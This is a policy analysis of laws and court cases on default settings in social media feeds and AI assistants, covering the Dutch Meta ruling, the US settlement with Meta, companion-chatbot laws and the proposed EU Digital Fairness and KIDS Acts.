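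After the Dutch ruling, the profiled feed remained the default, so users who do nothing still get posts chosen by Meta's algorithm. Users who switch feeds no longer have to switch again at every visit. The judge reasoned that opening another part of an app is not a decision to undo an earlier choice, and that having to repeat the choice wears people down, which the ruling calls "choice fatigue" (quoted in Fabbri, *Ineffective by design*).

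The judge had given Meta two weeks to change its Facebook and Instagram timelines, but Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. PONT Data&Privacy's *No immediate updating of Facebook and Instagram timelines for now* reports that Meta then asked for an extension to the end of January 2026 and was given until December 31. Meta introduced the changes on January 6, about three months after the ruling. This suggests that a company's estimate of how hard a default is to change is weak evidence of firm-level lock-in.

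On appeal, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it would do so in separate proceedings. It mainly argued that the case was no longer urgent after the Dutch elections of October 2025. On March 10, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) rejected that argument and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

Even the higher maximum is tiny for Meta. The company earned $59.36 billion from ads in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), or more than €10 million every half hour. Meta's compliance therefore suggests that it expected the change to cost little. A persistent option threatens advertising revenue much less than a new default does.

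The appeal judges also did not require changes to some of the old design. Bits of Freedom objected that iPhone users had to tap a small arrow beside "For You" to find the other Instagram feed, but the judges considered the arrow a familiar symbol. The group also complained that some functions disappeared when a user chose the non-profiled feed, but the judges did not rule on this because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. The non-profiled feed could therefore still lack functions that the profiled feed has.

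Checking compliance took months. About 4% of users were not due to get the changes until mid-March because, Meta said, it was still fixing bugs. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) says Meta also showed different groups of users different versions of the new interface, which made it hard to tell a test from a bug or a violation. By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta was complying with every order. Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court by May, and Fabbri notes that a win could let it restore the interface used in the rest of the EU.

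It is unclear how many Dutch users have chosen the non-profiled feed. Neither the appeal judgment nor the accounts by Bits of Freedom give a figure, and Fabbri leaves open whether people will use the control they have gained. In August 2025 the Commission was looking for contractors to study how often people switch to such feeds. In the X experiment, 24% of participants were already on the chronological feed, so a sizable minority may want one, but X is a different platform and offered the option as a tab at the top of the screen.

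Meta could answer the question with data it already has. For at least two months, about 4% of users kept the old interface while the rest had the new one. If Meta chose that group at random, comparing the two groups would show how persistence affects how much people use each feed and how long they spend in the app. Researchers without access to Meta's records could compare the Netherlands with Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, where the order does not apply.

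### Britain's code for children

Regulators have gone further with children's settings. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply. It applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, and the UK's data protection regulator considers it when enforcing privacy law. The code calls for high privacy settings by default, and for profiling to be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason that takes the child's best interests into account.

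Companies announced several changes in the summer before the deadline:

| Company | Change in 2021 | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Autoplay off by default | Ages 13 to 17 |
| TikTok | No push notifications from 9 p.m. | Ages 13 to 15 |
| TikTok | No push notifications from 10 p.m. | Ages 16 and 17 |
| Instagram | New accounts private by default | Under 16, or under 18 in some countries |

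YouTube's change to autoplay is the clearest reversal, since the feature had been on by default for six years. Instagram and TikTok kept the ranked feed as the default for teenagers despite the rule on profiling.

Most companies did not attribute these changes to the code, and they were also under pressure from the US Congress at the time. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the UK regulator, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The count peaked in 2021, which fits the code's deadline. Several of the changes applied far beyond Britain, so a rule in one country may have led companies to adopt a new default more widely, as long as the default covered only teenagers.

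Companies have published little about the effects of the new settings. Instagram said that in its tests eight in ten young people accepted the private setting when signing up. In 2023, TikTok gave every user under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which teenagers could extend by entering a passcode. Its tests found that average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or just over 1%, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024. Private accounts took little away from teenagers, while the time limit interrupted something they wanted to do and was easy to override.

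### American laws on addictive feeds

New York passed a law in June 2024 that bars platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed" (one ranked using data about them) without a parent's consent. It also bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without that consent. The state's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after those rules become final.

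California passed a similar law three months after New York, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it. The group argued that the First Amendment protects choosing and ordering posts as speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand for the time being. It reasoned that whether a feed counts as speech depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade group could not settle the question for all its members at once. But the court blocked a rule hiding like counts from minors by default. A lower court had already blocked the limits on notifications.

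Florida bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The law covers only platforms with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay or like counts, so in principle a company could avoid it by removing them. A court lifted an injunction against the law in 2025, and a lawsuit by Meta and other plaintiffs continues (Orlando Weekly).

In all three states, whether a child can use the old feed depends on a parent's consent or the child's age, and adults keep it. Legal challenges have delayed or narrowed the laws. Instagram began letting American teenagers make a chronological feed their default only in late 2026, under a settlement.

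### The 2026 verdict and the settlement with Meta

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms. TikTok had settled before the trial. According to Negreiro and Anaç, this was the first time a US jury had held major social media companies liable on these grounds. The $6 million in damages was small for companies of that size, but the verdict showed other plaintiffs that a jury could accept the argument.

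More expensive cases followed. EPIC, a privacy group, reports a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in New Mexico in August. That month Meta went on trial in a case brought by dozens of other states, and it settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. The attorneys general accused Meta of using features that drive children to compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) lists 47 states among the parties. Newsday reports that Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

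The settlement changes some defaults for under-18s and leaves others in place. The table combines the terms reported by PPC Land and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Feature on Facebook and Instagram | What a teenager gets without choosing | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps | Only a parent can raise the limit |
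| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | Only a parent can lift the block |
| Like counts | Hidden | Only a parent can show them |
| Ranked feed | Stays on | The teenager can choose a chronological feed as the default; a parent can impose it |
| Autoplay | Stays on | The teenager can turn it off; a parent can keep it off |
| Infinite scroll | Stays on, with a notice after 15 minutes and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | |

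The strictest rules limit how long people can use feeds but leave most feed conventions in place. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two-hour limit. Parents can approve more time for a day, a week or longer, so the limit's effect will depend on how many do.

Hiding like counts is close to what the federal court had stopped California from requiring. Meta could agree to a restriction that a state might have been unable to impose, because a company can give up free speech rights it could have defended in court. Settlements may therefore change American feeds faster than legislation, but only if a company fears losing at trial. The Massachusetts attorney general wants state lawmakers to go further than the settlement, though they had not agreed on their own rules at the time (CommonWealth Beacon, 2026).

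The states also set rules for how Meta asks teenagers to choose a feed. Within ten days of identifying a new teen account, and every 90 days after that, Meta must clearly offer the chronological feed, with neither answer preselected or more prominent. Teenagers can turn off the reminders. Repeated requests drew American bank customers back to overdraft coverage, but here they will remind teenagers that they can leave the ranked feed. If Meta or its auditor publishes the answers, they will provide rare evidence of how many teenagers want a chronological feed when asked neutrally.

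Meta's main objection to acting alone was competition. In the 2020 experiment, Instagram users who were switched to a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, and a teenager who reaches Instagram's two-hour limit can also turn to those apps. The settlement addresses this with a second stage that begins only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube become subject to equivalent limits. Meta's limit would then fall to one hour per app, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

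The payments to the states total up to roughly $17 billion, and about 30% of that also depends on rivals adopting equivalent rules and, under most versions of the terms, making comparable payments. This gives state governments a financial reason to pursue the other companies. Spread over ten years, the full amount would be less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue at its mid-2026 level. The two-hour limit may cost Meta more if teenagers who leave for other apps stay there as adults.

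The first-stage limits last five years. If no rival joins, Meta can then restore its old defaults, so to keep the limits the states will need either a new law or evidence that the limits helped.

### How the cases compare

The pattern in these cases fits the idea that new features are easier to remove, but it fits other explanations as well.

| Case | Age of the feature when authorities acted or companies changed it | Result for someone who does nothing | Published effect on use |
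|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards, EU | Weeks | Removed | None found |
| YouTube autoplay, under-18s | Six years | Off | None found |
| Ranked Instagram feed, Netherlands | Nine years | Still on, but a user's own choice now lasts | None found |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay, EU | More than ten years | No change so far | Not applicable |
| Like counts, US teenagers | 17 years on Facebook | Hidden under the settlement | Too early |
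| Ranked Instagram feed, US teenagers | Ten years | Still on, with an alternative offered | Too early |

A feature's age alone is a poor predictor of whether regulators can reverse it. Like counts are older than Instagram's ranking, yet the states won a new default for the counts and only an option for the ranking. Meta can hide the counts and still use likes to rank posts. Which users are affected also matters. YouTube could turn off autoplay for teenagers while keeping it for the adults who bring in most of its revenue. None of the completed cases turned off a core feed feature by default for adults.

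Usage figures are available only for TikTok's time limit, which had a tiny effect, so it is hard to say whether the other changes helped. The settlement should produce better evidence, since Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses affect heavy users. That evidence would be more useful if some teenagers got the pauses later than others, but the states did not require this.

Under the settlement, a new platform counts toward the industry-wide trigger if at least 5 million American teenagers use it each month, they average 30 minutes a day on it, and it offers the usual social features. Products that are mainly AI chatbots are exempt, so teenagers could move from a time-limited feed to a companion app that would not count as a rival required to adopt the same limits.

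## What do current rules require of assistants' defaults?

Most laws that apply to assistants' defaults are less than two years old, and few of them set a default. American states and China have regulated companion chatbots, mainly by requiring reminders, crisis support and, in China, an easy way to leave. The European Commission proposed two broader laws in autumn 2026. The Digital Fairness Act would let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive use, and the EU KIDS Act would require memory to be off by default for minors.

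### Companion chatbots in the United States

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The company must tell users at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. It must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

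Memory and unprompted questions therefore help decide whether New York's law applies, but the law doesn't limit either one. A system must meet all three criteria to count as a companion, so a company could avoid the law by switching memory off. Few companies would do this, because a notice every three hours is so easy to provide.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

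An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines compelling. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Oregon's legislature passed a law in 2026 with a similar rule for minors. A Duolingo-style streak might fall outside Oregon's rule because it grows predictably, by one each day.

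Washington State's 2026 law addresses proactive messages most directly. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from prompting minors to return for emotional support, or from simulating guilt or loneliness when a minor wants to leave. The second rule describes behavior much like the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Both states' laws apply from January 1, 2027.

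Several bills in Congress would go further for minors. One introduced in March 2026 would limit how chatbots use minors' data and ban features designed to create compulsive use, according to congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Whitford (2026) reported in July on a House bill that would require developers to disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* describes a Senate bill that would require children under 13 to use a family account. The article also reports that a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 to advance a separate bill restricting chatbots for children.

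### China's rules on human-like AI

China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026. The measures took effect on July 15 and apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover assistants that only answer questions or help with work.

Companies must remind people who use such a service for more than two hours at a stretch, and must not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must also provide an easy way to exit and stop when the user asks to leave. The exit rule covers adults, unlike Washington's rule on farewells. The regulator's December 2025 draft also required companies to give advance notice before withdrawing a feature, which Replika's users did not get in 2023.

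| Law | Status | Reminders | Rewards | Memory | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since November 2025 | Not a human: at the start and every three hours | No rule | Part of the definition of a companion | No rule |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Known minors: take a break, and not a human, every three hours | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Washington | Applies from January 2027 | Not a human: every three hours, or every hour for minors | No rule on streaks | No rule | No simulated guilt or distress toward minors |
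| Oregon | Applies from January 2027 | Minors: take a break | None on a variable schedule for minors | No rule | No simulated distress toward minors |
| China | In force since July 2026 | After two hours of continuous use | Companies may not make dependence a design goal | Users can delete their chat history | Easy exit for everyone |

None of these laws requires companies to turn memory off by default. The reminders also suit older kinds of chatbots better than the newest ones. A rule about continuous use applies to someone who chats all evening, but an agent that texts its user twice a day would never trigger it.

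### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, to replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Each EU country had written its own law to carry out the directive, while the new Act would apply directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the Commission can itself enforce only directly applicable rules. Under the Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

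The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers any company that targets EU consumers, including chatbot companies. It also states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The law on unfair practices protects people's commercial decisions, and without this wording a company could argue that staying in a free chat is not one. Under the new wording, a companion app that uses pleas to keep a user chatting could break the Act's general ban on manipulative interfaces even if the user never pays.

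Article 17 deals with addictive features. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that users must be able to disable features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy advisor at the campaign network European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions.

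According to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report, a draft leaked shortly before publication specified that the AI interactions at issue were those in which a system simulates a personal relationship to keep people engaged. The off switch would also cover notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. A dot's alert about a price cut on the user's new television would probably count as related to her activity, while a question from a Meta chatbot about her favorite soundtracks might not. Neither list includes memory.

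Nearly all of this can start switched on for adults. The blog describes only one feature that must be off by default, paid-for virtual currency in games that minors use, which stays off until a parent approves it. Selling paid loot boxes, whose contents are unknown to the buyer, to under-18s would be illegal, while adults would get an option to disable them.

The Act also contains rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, which would include OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from problems with such agents.

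### Why the Commission chose an off switch

The Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. The commissioner in charge, Michael McGrath, described the aim as "more choice and control for consumers" in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

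Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies design, test and profit from. She fears that, as with cookie banners, awkward controls will annoy people and politicians will use the annoyance as a reason to weaken the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out respondents who opposed action, and people who answer consultations tend to feel strongly about the subject.

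Meineck (2026) writes in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that the Act treats addictive mechanisms too gently. One critic told The Brussels Times that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros".

If streaks followed the average effect of defaults that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices, about 27 of every 100 users would have one only because it came switched on, though the true number could be far from that.

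The Act has protections that the cookie rules lacked. It would ban needlessly complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Article 29 would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the Act's new duties. American banks won back many overdraft customers by asking repeatedly. A company could not lawfully do that to someone who had turned a streak off, but the Act's protections start only once a user has found the setting.

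It is also unclear whether a company could cite the off switch as a defense. Some addictive features may already be illegal under the Act's general ban on manipulative design, and Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make clear that offering an opt-out does not make them legal.

### The EU KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. Its Article 14 would do what the Digital Fairness Act does not, and set a default for memory. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that it covers both AI companions and general chatbots that are accessible to minors:

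- By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- Companies must avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- Social networks, video platforms and games may not activate a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.
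- Companies must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterward, though the smallest firms are exempt from the monitoring.

The first rule would change the defaults in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for EU users whom the companies treat as minors. The third would matter most for Meta, which put its assistant inside WhatsApp and Messenger.

The Commission restricts memory because it lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. But Roeingh points out that if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that has forgotten them the next day may miss a warning. The safety exception addresses this, but to use it a company has to keep the old conversations and decide which parts matter, so a memory switched off by default would still exist, with a narrower use.

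He finds the rule on dependence harder to apply. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager may be doing what it should, and no single message shows where comfort turns into reliance. A warm manner can also come from how a company trained its model, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

*EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the proposal would also ban children under 13 from social media. Experts writing for the Commission had gone further in July, recommending that under-13s not have unsupervised access to AI companions either, according to *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (MLex, 2026).

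The KIDS Act would also create a natural experiment. Memory would be off by default for 17-year-olds and on by default for 18-year-olds, though the two groups are otherwise much alike. If memory discourages switching, users just over 18 should switch assistants less often than users just under 18.

### Older laws that already apply

In the EU, the GDPR comes closest to a rule on memory for adults. It requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists this among the duties that addictive design may breach. A company can argue that the data is necessary because remembering is the feature's purpose. The rule may still explain why OpenAI asked free users in Europe to opt in to ChatGPT's new memory in 2025 but switched it on automatically elsewhere.

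The Digital Services Act, the EU law under which the Commission stopped TikTok's reward program, now also applies to ChatGPT. taz's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026), a German newspaper report from August 31, describes a Commission decision to put ChatGPT and two other services under closer supervision. The strictest duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, or around the end of 2026, and include assessing the risks of a major new feature before launch. A streak feature in the part of ChatGPT that the decision covers would probably need such an assessment.

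In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, covering default settings and safeguards for some AI features (European Commission, 2026). They recommend that platforms turn off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default for minors. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the Act.

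A 2019 EU directive on digital content gives persona continuity some protection. If a company changes a service in a way that makes it worse for a consumer, and the effect is more than minor, it must warn her in advance and let her cancel without charge within 30 days. The company can avoid this by letting her keep the old version at no extra cost, which is roughly what Replika did for its older customers. The directive does not require a company to keep a persona, and it is unclear whether a colder manner counts as worse, especially when the new model performs better on most tasks.

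| Feature | Law or guidance already in place | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | GDPR: only necessary data by default | KIDS Act: off by default for minors, except for safety |
| Proactive messages | Washington, from 2027: no prompting minors to return for emotional support | Digital Fairness Act: off switch for notifications unrelated to the user's activity, in the leaked draft |
| Persona | EU directive: warning and a right to cancel after a harmful change | Digital Fairness Act: off switch for simulated relationships; KIDS Act: no relationships likely to make minors dependent |
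| Streaks | EU guidelines: off by default for minors, not binding | Digital Fairness Act: off switch |

### The right to take data elsewhere

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability. A user can get a copy, in a common machine-readable format, of the personal data she has provided to a company, and pass it to another company. She can also have it sent there directly where technically feasible. The company normally has a month to respond. The right applies only if the company processes the data on the basis of her consent or a contract with her.

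Whether a user can port an assistant's memories depends mainly on whether she "provided" the data. In 2017 guidance, European data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data a company observes, such as a person's search history, but not what the company infers from it. A user's chats are therefore portable, and so, most likely, is a saved note that she is vegetarian if she said so. A note that the model inferred, such as that she fears failure, probably is not.

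Article 20 would probably not cover about one in six of the saved memories that Dash and colleagues studied, because those memories had no direct basis in what the user had said. Background synthesis makes it harder to separate what the user said from what the system inferred, because a profile that the system rewrites every few days mixes the two in the same sentence.

A separate right of access, in Article 15, fills part of the gap because it covers all personal data about someone, including inferences. It does not include the right to have the data sent directly to a rival. In 2022, California's attorney general similarly concluded that companies must disclose their inferences about a person on request.

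The GDPR also does not require a new assistant to accept the data. Import tools are voluntary, and Google did not offer its own in the European Economic Area at launch, so Europeans had a stronger legal right to transfer their data but less help in doing so.

The Digital Markets Act would go further if it covered assistants. It requires gatekeepers, the largest platforms, to provide continuous, real-time access to a user's data, so a user could keep two assistants up to date instead of moving her data once. The law lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but none was among the 22 services the Commission designated in September 2023. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and its owner is large enough. ChatGPT easily meets the first threshold, but whether it meets the second depends on whom the Commission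 counts as a business user. In January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding on whether rival AI services get the same access to Android features as Gemini. That proceeding concerns competitors' access and would not change users' defaults.

### Acting early or waiting

The case for acting now rests on experience with regulating social media feeds. The Commission stopped TikTok's reward program within weeks, but its case on the app's infinite scroll was still open after more than two years. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, waiting to see whether assistants turn out differently would gain little, since OpenAI already sells ads. Companies would also have little to change if regulators acted early, since the main general assistants have no prominent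 streaks to give up.

Opponents doubt that "addictive design" is a meaningful category. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank whose funders include large technology companies, calls the category made-up and points out that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder. It also argues that defining a feature by compulsive or excessive use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. The Commission's test does depend heavily on what a company could foresee. But a rule against unfair design does not need a medical diagnosis, just as a rule against hidden fees does not. The lack of evidence is a stronger objection to a ban than to an off switch, which satisfied users can ignore.

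In the public consultation, Apple, Google and TikTok argued that existing EU law already deals with these harms. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, this argument has some surface appeal because the Digital Services Act already bans deceptive interfaces on platforms. That ban does not cover every app or website, a gap the Digital Fairness Act would close. The German government also objected in October, according to 东方财富网. It preferred to amend the existing directive and thought the Commission had not sufficiently shown why a regulation was necessary.

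The Commission estimates that the Act would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time, and cost companies €678 million a year in compliance. These estimates cover practices that range from subscriptions to hidden fees, so they are of little use for estimating the value of switching off a streak. The compliance estimate also excludes revenue from advertising that companies would no longer sell.

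Writing an immature design into law is riskier for some features than for others. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, so courts would have no earlier cases to draw on. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced its daily summaries of chats with separate memory entries, a month after OpenAI had moved the other way. A law requiring either method would already be out of date for one of the two companies. Rules on whether memory is on by default, and on what happens when a user deletes it, could still apply after both changes.

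Turning memory off by default for minors would also inconvenience some of them. A student with dyslexia, for example, would have to ask for the right format in every chat until someone turned memory on. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* supports common youth-safety rules in Europe "without limiting access to beneficial tools". The company has a commercial interest in that position, but the concern is reasonable. How much a young person loses would depend on how easily she or a parent could change the setting, and Article 14's words "by default" seem to allow such changes.

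Lawmakers can make it easier to correct mistakes in their rules. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission update its provisions on deceptive and addictive design without a new law, and Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole list of banned practices. The Commission could then extend the rules to new tricks quickly, but companies would be less certain about what is legal. In 2026, Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to its technology commission (JCOTS) for study instead of passing them. The commission's report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), recommends privacy-respecting defaults and a review of each law's effects once it is in force. A review would work best if companies had to report how many users changed each setting, but none of the American state laws or China's measures requires this.
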